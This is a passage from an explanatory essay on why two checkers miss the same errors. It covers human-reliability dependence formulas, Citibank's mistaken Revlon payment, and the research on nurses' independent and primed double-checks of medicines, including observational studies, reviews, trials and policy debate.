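Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula,

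a + (1 − a) × N,

where a is the degree of dependence. It is 0 at the zero level, then 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and finally 1. One way to read the formula is that the second person is bound to repeat the first one's miss in a share a of cases, and checks independently in the rest.

Even at low dependence, the product rule greatly underestimates how often two very careful people will miss the same error. If two people each miss 1% of errors, the rule predicts that both will miss one in 10,000. At low dependence, both miss about six in 10,000, and at high dependence about 50.

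In the electronics experiment, the first inspection missed 55% of defects, and the second missed 73% of those that were left (40 of every 55). If dependence caused all of this decline in detection, the degree of dependence was about 0.39 on the same scale, between the moderate and high levels.

Analysts choose a level of dependence by judgment. Swain and Guttmann tell them to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time or space, or when the people doing them see them as parts of one job. If two levels seem plausible, analysts should use the higher, and they should reconsider if the joint failure probability is suspiciously low. For several people checking the same routine work, the handbook says to assume high dependence between checkers and to count no benefit from a third. It estimates that a checker using a written procedure misses 10% of errors, so with high dependence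 a second checker would miss about half of those.

Little evidence supports the numbers in the formulas. Swain and Guttmann tried other ways of dividing the scale and rejected those whose results they found unrealistic. One made joint errors seem too rare, and another made the step from zero to low dependence too large. They called the values they chose interim and said that analysts should use real data wherever it was available. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades.

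Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate dependence from data, using students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. Estimated dependence ranged from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate came from 12 to 16 trials, in which only one or two students failed at both actions, so one student's result could change it drastically. All eight pairs had at least one double failure, and excluding any pairs without one probably made dependence look stronger than it was.

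The students were also performing successive actions themselves, not checking each other. Most of Swain and Guttmann's chapter on dependence likewise concerns one person doing several tasks, so applying the formulas to two approvers is an extrapolation that neither work tests. The NRC has since published a different model, based on how a first failure changes the circumstances in which people carry out later actions. For an approval, that would mean examining what the second approver sees and believes once the first has signed.

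### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank made an expensive mistake of this kind in August 2020. It was handling loans for the cosmetics company Revlon and had to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest as part of a restructuring. Most of the loans were not due for another three years, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), but Citibank repaid the lenders in full by mistake, sending them nearly $900 million of its own money.

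Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan described what happened in a February 2021 opinion. Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, could not pay the interest as the restructuring required unless staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They then had to divert the principal, the amount originally lent, to an internal Citibank account called a wash account. According to the bank's manual, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, "principal", "front" and "fund", but they entered it only in "principal".

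Citibank required what it called six-eye approval, in which one person enters a payment, a second checks it and a third approves it. The first two worked for Wipro, a contractor in India, and the third was a senior manager at Citibank in the United States. All three believed that filling in the principal field was enough to send the principal to the wash account. The second person told the manager it was set to go there when he asked for approval. The manager replied that it looked good and repeated that the principal was going to that account.

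Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not show the amount. The warning was consistent with what the staff believed, since they intended the interest to leave the bank. Even after Citibank discovered the error the next day, the manager first reported it to technical support as a software fault.

Three people would rarely misunderstand the same thing independently, but if all three had picked up the same belief about how Flexcube worked, they would be wrong together as often as any one of them alone. The court's findings don't show how they came to share it. In Yellman's terms, a common external cause seems likely, perhaps earlier practice or the confusing software. The email may also have caused a cascading failure by presenting the wash account as already settled.

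The emails also make it hard to blame the whole failure on laziness. The second and third approvers both considered where the principal was going and got it wrong. Reading the manual would have corrected them and could have prevented the error, but people seldom look up an instruction they are sure they already know. Looking longer at the principal field, which was filled in correctly, would have reassured them further.

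Some lenders returned the money, but others refused to give back about $500 million. The district court let them keep it, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, and Citibank settled with the last ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. The bank could have avoided the dispute if one approver, even one who knew nothing about the three fields, had been shown the total to be sent and compared it with the expected $7.8 million.

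### Different information, tools and expertise

Extra effort mostly helps approvers catch errors that are already easy to see. Suppose both approvers in the example of uneven difficulty work harder and cut their miss rate for easy errors from 5% to 1%, while their miss rate for hard errors stays the same. The pair's overall miss rate falls only from 21.25% to 21.13%. The handbook's formulas give a similar result. At high dependence, a second approver who cuts N from 10% to 1% still misses 50.5% of what the first missed, compared with 55% before. Effort helps more when an error is hard only because finding it takes time.

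Choosing an approver with different expertise can do far more. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's result in 1989 to programs that teams write by different methods. For two approvers whose miss probabilities are m₁ and m₂,

chance that both miss = (average m₁) × (average m₂) + covariance of m₁ and m₂.

The covariance is positive if the two approvers tend to find the same errors hard, and negative if errors that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If the second approver still misses 35% of errors overall, but misses 65% of those the first finds easy and only 5% of those the first finds hard, then every error has a 3.25% chance (0.05 × 0.65) of getting past both, well below the 12% that independence would give.

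Giving approvers different information can also make them less likely to share mistakes. Downer calls this functional diversity in engineering, and gives the example of U.S. Navy navigators who compare a ship's position from satellite data with its bearing from known landmarks. Similarly, one approver can confirm a supplier's bank details by calling a number already on file while a colleague checks the invoice. The call is not an independent check if the number on file came from the same invoice.

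Sometimes a different tool or method is enough to make a second check more independent of the first. Swain and Guttmann assign high dependence to a person who adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same direction. They assign low dependence if the person adds from the bottom up the second time. By their formulas, if a single check has a 10% chance of missing an error, this change cuts the chance of missing it both times from 5.5% to 1.45%. Changing direction would not help with a badly written 3 that looks like an 8, or with an ambiguous instruction, because people tend to read these the same way each time.

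Such differences rarely bring complete independence. According to Downer, experiments suggest that systems with different designs are safer together than identical ones, but less safe than the product rule predicts. Different designs can still share an assumption about what is normal. For example, a 20-pound swan will strain any engine built to withstand 4-pound birds. Jones (2025) notes that external events and shared vulnerabilities may still cause common failures.

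A second approver with a different background may also be the better choice despite being less accurate overall. If the original approver misses 35% of errors, adding someone who misses half of all errors, easy and hard alike, brings the joint miss rate down to 17.5%. Adding an approver just like the first brings it down only to 21%. An organisation needs records of which errors each approver misses to find the better partner, because a single accuracy score would favour the approver who is just like the first.

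## How double-checks of medicines are done on hospital wards

When two nurses check a medicine, one who has been told what the check should find may approve the other's mistake. Many hospitals try to prevent this with independent double-checks, in which each nurse verifies every step without telling the other what to expect. If one nurse does tell the other, the double-check is called primed. When researchers watched nurses in a hospital that required independent double-checks, nearly all the checks they saw were primed.

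### The procedure and its origin

Under the policy at that hospital, a children's hospital in Sydney, one nurse asked a second to check a medicine. The second nurse had to read the doctor's order, look up when the child last had a dose and work out the right dose for the child's weight. The second nurse then checked the drug, any liquid used to dilute it, and the amount in the syringe or the number of tablets. The second nurse also had to confirm the child's identity. The first nurse stayed throughout, but neither was allowed to mention the details to the other before or during the check.

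Suppose a doctor orders 5 mg/kg of a drug for a child who weighs 12 kg, and each millilitre of the medicine contains 20 mg. The child needs 60 mg, or 3 ml, but the first nurse miscalculates and draws up 6 ml. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out 3 ml from the order, then looks at the syringe and sees that it holds too much. In a primed double-check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and asks the second to confirm that it contains 6 ml. It does, so the second nurse agrees without checking whether 6 ml is the right dose.

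Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces double-checking to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. She writes that the practice spread around the world before anyone tested whether it reduced errors on wards. Konwinski, Miller and Steenland (2021), in *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety*, argue that the theory concerned purely technical systems and that nothing in the literature supports applying it to people. That goes too far, since Martin Landau applied it to government offices in 1969, though he did not base his argument on nurses preparing medicines.

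The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, still uses the product rule to argue for double-checks. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* cites studies in which a second person caught up to 95% of errors, and calculates that a double-check could cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The 95% figure comes from studies of pharmacy work. A pharmacist can often check a finished product away from the person who prepared it, whereas a nurse on a ward usually checks with that person standing alongside.

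### What observers saw in Sydney

Westbrook and her colleagues published their study of the Sydney hospital in 2021. Over 22 weeks in 2016, seven trained observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications followed 298 nurses on nine wards between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. They watched the nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children, and recorded the drug, the amount, how the nurse gave it and what kind of double-check took place. A reviewer later compared these records with the children's medication charts to find errors, without knowing whether anyone had double-checked the dose, so the reviewer's opinion of double-checking could not influence the count.

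Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses could generally decide whether to double-check the rest, which included vitamins, skin creams and oral antibiotics.

| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double-check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete or no double-check | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
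| Errors per 100 doses with a double-check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without a complete one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The observers classed a double-check as primed if one nurse gave away the answer at even a single step. Some primed checks may therefore have been largely independent, and the researchers could not test whether more priming led to more errors. On the other hand, the nurses knew somebody was watching them, which normally makes people follow rules more closely, so they are unlikely to have checked independently more often when nobody was there.

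The error rates look alarming because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from mistakes in timing. One dose could also contain several errors. With errors this common, the prevalence effect does not easily explain why second nurses let so many through, though it could still apply to the few errors that would seriously harm a child. Nurses may also have shared habits that broke the manufacturer's instructions, so the second nurse would have seen nothing wrong.

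### Reading the Sydney results

The odds ratio compares the odds of an error with and without a double-check. The odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of none, so a ratio below 1 means errors were less likely with a double-check. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of patients, nurses and circumstances. Where policy required a double-check, they found no significant association between double-checking and errors, or between double-checking and how much harm the errors could have done (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.65 to 1.15).

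This finding applies to primed double-checks. The observers saw only 43 independent double-checks in the whole study, too few to analyse separately, so the researchers combined the two kinds. The study therefore doesn't show how many errors, if any, independent double-checks prevent.

The result doesn't rule out a useful benefit, even for primed checks. If half of the doses without a double-check contained an error, the odds ratio of 0.65 at one end of the interval would mean that double-checking cut the error rate to 39%, while the 1.21 at the other end would mean that it raised the rate to 55%. The estimate is imprecise partly because nurses followed the policy so often that only 231 doses went without a full double-check. Up to 104 of those had a partial one, which would make the two groups more alike and any benefit harder to detect.

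Nurses also decided which required checks to skip. If they skipped checks on simple doses, the unchecked doses would have contained fewer errors anyway, hiding a benefit of checking. Checking would look better than it was if nurses skipped checks when rushed, because those doses would have contained more errors anyway. The statistical adjustment can only account for circumstances that the observers recorded.

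Where double-checks were optional, nurses double-checked 416 doses, and these had fewer errors than the doses they didn't double-check. The difference came mainly from wrong-dose errors, which occurred in 17 per 100 doses with a double-check and 29 per 100 without. Only seven of these checks were independent, so if the checks caused the improvement, primed checks can still help. A colleague may check more carefully when a nurse asks for help with a doubtful calculation than when the policy requires the check.

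But nurses were more likely to make optional checks when they were not multitasking, and an unhurried nurse may make fewer errors even without a colleague's check. Nurses with less than two years' experience also made more optional checks. If they asked for checks on the doses they found hardest, the comparison would understate how much the checks helped. Only a trial that assigned checks at random could show whether the checks or the circumstances made the difference.

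The study also does not establish that optional checks work better than required ones. The two odds ratios, 0.89 and 0.71, have widely overlapping intervals. If the estimates are independent and the true ratios are the same, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

The researchers also did not measure how carefully anyone checked. The second nurse may have missed errors after hearing the expected answer, or may have relied on the first nurse to be careful. A confusing label may have misled them both. Second nurses may also have caught many errors, while first nurses made more because they expected a check. The researchers counted errors in the medicines that children received, so any of these explanations would fit the results.

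Forbidding nurses to tell each other the answer would help with priming but not with social loafing. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to plant errors, compare the same nurses working alone, in primed pairs and in independent pairs, and record what each nurse examined. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a simulation trial, compared independent double-checks with single checks and found some evidence of loafing.

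### Two systematic reviews

Earlier research does little to help interpret the Sydney results. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, searched six databases and found 16 relevant studies. Nine asked health workers for their opinions or experiences, two did this and also reported some figures on errors, and two were earlier reviews. Only three were purely quantitative, including one randomised trial on wards. The review found insufficient evidence to support or refute double-checking.

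One of the other quantitative studies covered 195 errors reported at a Glasgow children's hospital, of which 130 had occurred despite a double-check and 58 without one. In the other seven cases, nobody could tell whether there had been a double-check. These numbers don't show whether errors were more common among double-checked doses, because that depends on what share of doses nurses had double-checked. If they had double-checked 90% of doses, errors would have been about a quarter as common among those as among the rest, but if they had double-checked half, errors would have been more than twice as common.

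The same study found that the hospital's pharmacy reported 9.8 dispensing errors per year before it introduced double-checks and six per year afterwards. These rates come from only 18 and 21 reports, so the fall could be due to chance. Staff may also have reported a smaller share of the errors they made.

In the third quantitative study, ten nurses in Canada acted as second checkers of chemotherapy pumps in a simulation. They caught 51% of planted errors with an old checklist and 59% with a new one. Catching 59% of errors would reduce an error rate of 10% to about 4%, not to ISMP's 0.5%. The new checklist included a specific instruction to check the patient's identity, and nurses caught 80% of identity errors with it, compared with 15% with the old one. Some second checkers may therefore miss errors because nobody has told them exactly what to check.

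Koyama and colleagues reviewed the evidence again in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and found 13 studies: ten observational studies, two randomised trials in hospitals and one in a simulation. They rated only three as good. One of these found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 studies investigated whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

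The good study with a favourable result covered 1,058 doses at a Finnish hospital. Nurses double-checked 81% of them, and double-checking was associated with lower odds of an error (odds ratio 0.44, interval 0.27 to 0.72). The association was much stronger than in Sydney, but again the nurses were not randomly assigned to double-check. Five of the 13 studies relied at least partly on staff to report errors, and staff cannot report errors they don't notice.

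Koyama and colleagues also found that nurses carried out between 52% and 97% of the double-checks that policy required. This measure, called adherence, can be high even when the checks are poor. In Sydney, nurses completed some kind of double-check for 93.5% of the doses that needed one, but only 1% met the policy's requirement that the check be independent. Just three of the 13 studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

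Adherence also varies by step. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Alsulami and colleagues observed nurses in a British children's hospital completing 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but independently checking the dose calculation only 30% of the time. A separate calculation takes longer than comparing the name on a bottle with the name on a chart, but it is also the step at which a second nurse working alone is least likely to repeat a colleague's mistake.

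### Policy and practice in England

If policies are vague, clearer ones might produce more independent checks. For *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (2026), Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson asked 118 English hospital trusts, which run public hospitals, for their policies. They received documents from 94 trusts and could use those from 82. They also surveyed medication safety officers, and 48 replied.

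| What the policy contained | Share of 82 trusts |
|---|---|
| Double-check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids | 100% |
| Double-check for medicines given to children | 78% |
| Double-check for complex calculations | 78% |
| Double-check for intravenous medicines | 77% |
| Double-check for chemotherapy or other cell-killing drugs | 59% |
| Statement that the double-check must be independent | 63% |
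| Explanation of how to do one, or why independence matters | 26% |

Trusts require double-checks of controlled drugs partly to prevent theft, and a primed check may serve that purpose well enough.

Halligan and colleagues suggest that the differences between trusts may have arisen from local events, such as a trust adding a medicine to its list after an error involving it. Investigators can easily recommend another double-check without anyone testing whether it would have prevented the error. As the list grows, nurses have less time for each check.

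Only 4% of the safety officers thought that staff always followed their trust's policy on checking. Another 29% chose "most of the time", 33% "some of the time" and 6% "rarely", while the rest were unsure or did not answer. These are the impressions of officers who do not double-check medicines themselves, and most of those invited did not reply. One officer said that a nurse can prime a colleague out of politeness, by asking "can you check this morphine?" instead of asking what the drug is.

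Halligan and colleagues think unclear policies may partly explain why practice departs from them. But the Sydney hospital's policy clearly set out the steps, stressed independence and included a flow chart of each nurse's role, yet nurses checked independently only 1% of the time. Some of them may never have read it. *Nurses’ knowledge about the double-checking process for medicines administration*, a survey at a British children's hospital, found that only 30 of 48 nurses had seen the written policy there, and only one of the 35 who defined a double-check gave an answer that matched it.

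### The time a second nurse takes

In Sydney, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each double-check. The average was 7.9 minutes for intravenous medicines and 5.5 for others. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, so the researchers estimated that double-checks took 133 hours of second nurses' time a day, or nearly 17 eight-hour shifts. That time cost about A$2.7 million a year. Westbrook has since estimated that double-checks take about 300 hours a day in a children's hospital that gives more than 3,000 doses a day.

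Double-checks take less time on some wards. An older Australian trial in a geriatric unit estimated that having one nurse give medicines instead of two would save 17.1 hours per 1,000 doses, or about one minute per dose. Its patients took relatively simple medicines, such as tablets, while children often need doses calculated from their weight.

The Sydney estimate leaves out the time spent looking for a second nurse. At a children's hospital in Michigan, Konwinski and colleagues found that the search took 2 to 32 minutes and averaged 7.5. Once the first nurse had scanned a medicine that needed a double-check, the computer stayed locked until a colleague signed off. Recording the check took at least another five minutes because it involved so many screens. A later study by Konwinski and others, reported by the website Patient Safety Solutions, found that double-checks in a children's intensive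 care unit took an average of 9.7 minutes, compared with 1.94 for single checks.

A second nurse who has left another patient to do the check has good reason to finish quickly. It is faster to hear the drug and dose from the first nurse than to look them up in the order and redo the calculation. The incentive models also predict that the second nurse will rely on the first.

### Why nurses seldom check independently

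Nurses who prime one another generally still see value in double-checks. Of 274 nurses surveyed in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, 95% agreed that double-checking was good practice in cancer care. But many nurses think of it as something two people do together. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, and three-quarters preferred to do the check jointly.

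The layout of a ward can make independent checks difficult even for nurses who want to do them. Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024) spent 230 hours observing three children's wards in England for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*. The rooms for storing and preparing medicines were small and had other uses. In one, a computer on a trolley took up as much space as a person, so the room was overcrowded when two nurses worked there. Two nurses sharing a screen and a small worktop will find it hard not to see or hear each other's answers.

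Alarms, telephones, the front door and questions from parents interrupted nurses on these wards while they prepared medicines. Zhao and colleagues report that in the British survey, 85% of nurses named interruptions as an obstacle to double-checking, and 65% named the lack of an available second nurse. An interruption sets a nurse back much more during an independent calculation than while confirming a colleague's answer, because a nurse who loses track halfway through the calculation has to start again.

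Rank and trust can also weaken double-checks. Hospital staff interviewed for Armitage's *Double checking medicines* (2008) described deferring to authority, feeling less responsible, checking automatically and lacking time. *Double-checking medication administration* (Ramasamy, Baysari and colleagues, 2013) quotes a senior nurse who finds it annoying when new graduates ask for a double-check on a busy ward and wants them to "just trust me on this one". A junior nurse who insists on repeating the calculation may seem to be accusing a colleague of carelessness.

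Nurses in one Australian focus-group study said they were more likely to double-check when they trusted their colleagues less. This fits Cheng's model better than the idea that people stop trying when they expect others to slack. An experienced, well-liked nurse may therefore be checked the least, even on the rare occasions when they are wrong.

Two signatures don't show whether the second checker worked independently or was primed by the first. Staff may also disagree about what the second signature means. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English trusts, describes one trust where the second signature was meant, under the policy, to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. Nurses in a focus group there thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe.

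Hospital software could record the second nurse's own dose calculation as well as a signature. The nurse would enter the dose before the software displayed the first nurse's figure, and the software would then compare the two. This would take longer. It would work best if the second nurse did the calculation before seeing the prepared medicine, because otherwise the nurse could copy the amount from the syringe.

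## Trials of single against double checks of medicines

Nurses on a ward partly choose which doses to double-check, so observers cannot easily separate the effect of the check from the reasons for making it. In a trial, researchers decide which doses two nurses check, and if they plant the errors, they also know how many there were to find. Trials so far have mostly favoured the double-check, but the most recent trial's first author wants hospitals to stop requiring it.

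### Planted errors in a simulated emergency

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treat a simulated adult patient with sepsis. They randomly assigned 21 pairs to give insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, and 22 pairs to give midazolam, a sedative that needed only a single check. Both groups faced a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a vial of the wrong drug.

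| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double-check | Product rule's prediction | Odds ratio for catching it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 17% | 5.0 (0.90 to 27.74) |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 79% | 19.9 (1.0 to 408.5) |

All 21 pairs that double-checked noticed the wrong vial, but 14 of them missed the wrong dose, as did 20 of the 22 pairs in the single-check group. Checkers can spot a wrong vial by reading its label, but they have to redo the calculation to find a wrong dose.

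The double-check did better than the product rule predicts for both errors, which is a reason to be suspicious. The intervals are so wide that chance could explain the result. Koyama and colleagues also point out in their review that nurses may take more care over insulin than over midazolam, whatever the policy, so part of the difference may not be due to the second nurse. But four of the 22 pairs in the single-check group chose to double-check anyway, which would have made the groups more alike.

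A second nurse sometimes made the check worse. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* mentions cases in this simulation where a more experienced partner talked an inexperienced nurse out of acting on a suspected error. A unanimity rule prevents this only if approvers record their objections before anyone can dispute them.

### Two trials with real patients

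Researchers have also run two randomised trials on working wards, which Koyama and colleagues rated as only fair in quality. The older trial, published in 1992, took place in the Australian geriatric unit where single checks saved about a minute per dose. Two wards switched between single and double checks in opposite orders, while a third double-checked throughout. Over 46 weeks, nurses gave 129,234 doses of medicines that patients swallowed, inhaled or put on their skin. The researchers recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, or 29% fewer.

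Double-checking therefore prevented 0.86 recorded errors per 1,000 doses. It took an extra 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, or about 20 hours for each recorded error prevented. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers relied on nurses to report some kinds of error and probably missed many. Errors became rarer on all three wards as the trial went on, so taking part may have made nurses more careful whichever way they checked.

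The other trial, published in 2016, covered 5,238 insulin injections given to 266 patients with diabetes at an American hospital. The researchers randomly assigned five units either to double-check insulin or to follow the hospital's usual policy, which required only one nurse. The odds of an error were 28% lower with double-checks, but only 15% lower after the researchers allowed for the same nurses giving many of the injections, with an interval from 41% lower to 21% higher.

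Even that estimate probably makes double-checking look safer than it was. In the units that double-checked, the researchers counted errors that nurses reported anonymously, which would have left out any the nurses overlooked. In the other units, they searched the medical records. Neither ward trial measured how faithfully nurses carried out the checks, so the results cannot show whether independence matters.

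### Enforcing independent checks

Westbrook and colleagues enforced independent double-checking in a simulation trial published in March 2026. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part, two at a time, in 41 two-hour sessions. In every session, the nurses gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double-checks. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and the sets of medicines. Because every nurse used both methods, differences in nurses' skill could not easily distort the comparison.

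The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to detect an error. They detected 72.2% overall.

| Nurses | Single check (95% interval) | Independent double-check (95% interval) | Product rule's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% (60.9 to 71.4) | 77.7% (72.9 to 81.9) | 88.6% |
| Experienced (five years or more) | 63.2% (56.5 to 69.4) | 82.5% (77.0 to 86.8) | 86.5% |
| Early-career (under five years) | 73.0% (63.6 to 80.7) | 67.0% (57.3 to 75.4) | 92.7% |

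In the main result, after statistical adjustment, the double-check's detection rate was 11% higher than the single check's, with an interval from 1% to 21%. Before adjustment, the share of errors that got through was 33.7% with a single check and 22.3% with a double-check, a reduction of about a third. The product rule predicts 11.4% for the double-check.

Only experienced nurses clearly benefited. Their adjusted detection rate was 26% higher with a double-check, and the share of errors they missed fell by more than half. For early-career nurses, the adjusted rate was 2% lower, but the interval runs from 14% lower to 11% higher, so double-checking may have helped or hurt them a little. If the estimates for the two groups are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Experience may not be the cause, since the researchers could not assign it at random.

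Early-career nurses also caught more errors than experienced nurses when checking alone. They may have followed each step more closely because they had learned the procedure more recently. Experienced nurses left more errors for a colleague to find, so double-checking could help them more.

The product rule's predictions assume that both nurses are equally good, but pairing an early-career nurse with an experienced one changes the prediction little. If each caught errors independently at their solo rate, the two would catch 90.1% of errors, still far above the 67.0% in the trial.

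Roughly half the doses in the trial contained a planted error. Serious errors are much rarer on a ward, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see, so single and double checks might both catch a smaller share of them in practice. Double-checking took about five minutes longer per set of medicines, even though a colleague was already in the room.

### Loafing by the first checker

The researchers tested for social loafing by comparing the errors each nurse detected alone with those the same nurse detected as the first checker in a double-check. The first checker in an independent double-check gets no useful information from the colleague, so the task is the same in both cases, and the main difference is knowing that somebody else will also check. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone.

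Bertović and Cymek found the reverse in their inspection experiments, where first checkers kept up their effort. A new nurse may expect the colleague beside them to be more capable, while Cymek's participants knew little about their partners. The nurses also had to prepare the drug as well as check it, so they may have been more tempted to leave part of the checking to someone else.

The comparison measures what nurses detected, not how hard they looked. An early-career nurse who searched as carefully as ever might have noticed an odd dose but waited to see whether the colleague would mention it. That would be diffusion of responsibility in deciding whether to speak. The comparison also leaves out the effort of the second checker, whose task differed because another nurse had already checked the medicines.

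Loafing of this size would not be enough to explain the early-career result. If nurses caught 73% of errors alone, and this was 26% more than they caught as first checkers, they caught about 58% as first checkers. With an independent second checker who still caught 73%, the pair would catch 89%. If the second checker loafed as much as the first, the pair would catch 82%. The pairs actually caught 67%, so the second checkers must have loafed more than the first, or something else also went wrong. The two nurses may have deferred to each other or missed the same errors.

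Uneven difficulty explains at least part of the shortfall from the product rule, because two careful nurses will tend to miss the same hard errors. It could explain all of the overall gap. If nurses miss almost none of one half of the errors and two-thirds of the other half, a nurse working alone misses about a third of all errors. Two nurses who are each as careful as the one working alone together miss about 22%, as in the trial. The wrong vial and the wrong dose in the 2018 simulation differed in difficulty by nearly that much.

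Uneven difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the early-career nurses' results. Experienced nurses came within four percentage points of the product rule, so uneven difficulty seems to have reduced the share of errors they caught only slightly, unless having a colleague made them more careful and hid the effect. The difficulty of the errors would have to vary much more for early-career nurses than for experienced ones to explain a 26-point shortfall. Uneven difficulty alone also cannot make two nurses catch fewer errors than one of them would. If the fall from 73% to 67% was more than chance, the early-career nurses must have checked less well when they had a colleague.

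### Removing double-checks from a children's intensive care unit

The children's hospital in Michigan where nurses spent an average of 7.5 minutes looking for a colleague stopped requiring double-checks in its intensive care unit. It kept them for chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition because nurses gave these by a different process. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) compared the periods before and after the change. Over 40 months, nurses in the unit gave 37,968 doses of high-risk medicines to 4,417 children.

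Konwinski and colleagues reported in 2021 that the error rate for the medicines concerned fell from 1.21% to 0.78% in the first year of single checks, and they took this as support for the change. The longer study found no significant difference between the two periods in reported errors, deaths or length of stay.

Reported errors are a poor measure here because a second nurse may notice and report a mistake that the first nurse missed. When a nurse works alone, the same mistake may go unreported, so reports could stay the same or fall while errors rose. Deaths and length of stay don't depend on reports, but they are insensitive to errors. Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that only 1% to 4% of administration errors harm the patient, so even a large increase in errors might not have shown up in either measure.

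After the change, nurses looked for a colleague only when they had a question, which cut the time they spent looking by 95%. The hospital estimated that this saved about five hours of nursing time a day with the unit half full. If less hurried nurses made fewer mistakes, that benefit of dropping the rule could have offset errors that a second nurse would have caught. The study cannot separate the two effects.

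Results might be worse in a hospital with less technology. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024) suggests that in Michigan, computers probably calculated the doses and barcode scanners made many of the checks a second nurse would make. But a scanner only compares the medicine with the order. The same article describes a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10. The computer confirmed that the nurse had the right patient, drug and dose. The nurse became suspicious only after giving the injection, then drew blood for an urgent test and gave the patient glucose. The test confirmed low blood sugar.

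A second nurse who compared the syringe with the order would have reached the same result as the computer. To catch the error, someone had to ask whether 100 units made sense for this patient, which either a nurse working alone or a colleague could do.

Nurses liked single checks, but their approval is weak evidence of safety. The share in favour rose from 58% to 91% after a briefing on the reasons for the change, before the nurses had tried the new system. After a year of single checks, 92% were in favour, and the same share felt encouraged to ask questions about medicines.

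### Whether to keep mandatory double-checks

Westbrook argued in May 2026 that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when a dose needs one. She estimates that double-checks cost Australian hospitals about A$5 million a day. They also delay pain relief and antibiotics, and take the second nurse away from other patients. She and her colleagues have formed a coalition of children's hospitals, policymakers, clinicians and consumers to help hospitals drop the requirement.

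Pairs of nurses detected more planted errors than single nurses in the 2026 trial, although she writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect them when working in pairs than when checking alone. Presumably the 10% refers to each nurse's detection rate as first checker, in which case both statements can be true. A 10% drop would take a nurse from 66% to about 60%, and two such nurses would still catch 84% if they missed errors independently. Each nurse's rate would have to drop to 42% before a pair caught no more than one nurse checking alone.

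The Michigan study found no significant increase in the errors that staff reported after double-checks were removed, though she also cites it as showing that the removal caused no increase in errors. Her strongest practical argument is that the nurses in her trial overwhelmingly said independent double-checks were not feasible on busy wards. A hospital that can only get primed double-checks cannot count on the gain that experienced nurses made in the simulation.

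ISMP, the main defender of the double-check, opposes requiring one for every high-risk medicine or every child, because too many checks leave no time to do any of them properly. It considers barcode scanning better for confirming the right drug and patient, but says a second nurse may be better for catching a wrongly programmed pump or a mixed-up infusion line. In its example, a doctor, a computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists on a cancer ward have all calculated or checked a patient's body surface area. The hospital may have another nurse recalculate it while nobody checks that the patient is receiving the chemotherapy on the right day of the treatment cycle.

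ISMP and Westbrook both think hospitals double-check too much. ISMP wants each hospital to decide in advance which tasks are dangerous enough to need a second person, while Westbrook would leave the decision to the nurse giving the dose.

In September 2019, ISMP replied to the review by Koyama and colleagues, maintaining that all seven studies that had tested double-checks found fewer errors with them. The review's own figures do not support this. In a study of 12 rural American hospitals, a larger share of errors reached the patient when nurses double-checked (nine of ten) than when they checked singly (16 of 23), though these numbers are very small.

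Another of the seven compared a seven-month period of single-checking with a seven-month period of double-checking at a hospital in Victoria, Australia, with four reported errors in one period and five in the other. Koyama and colleagues place the four errors in the double-checking period, whereas *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* places them in the single-checking period, but a difference of one error is no evidence for either method.

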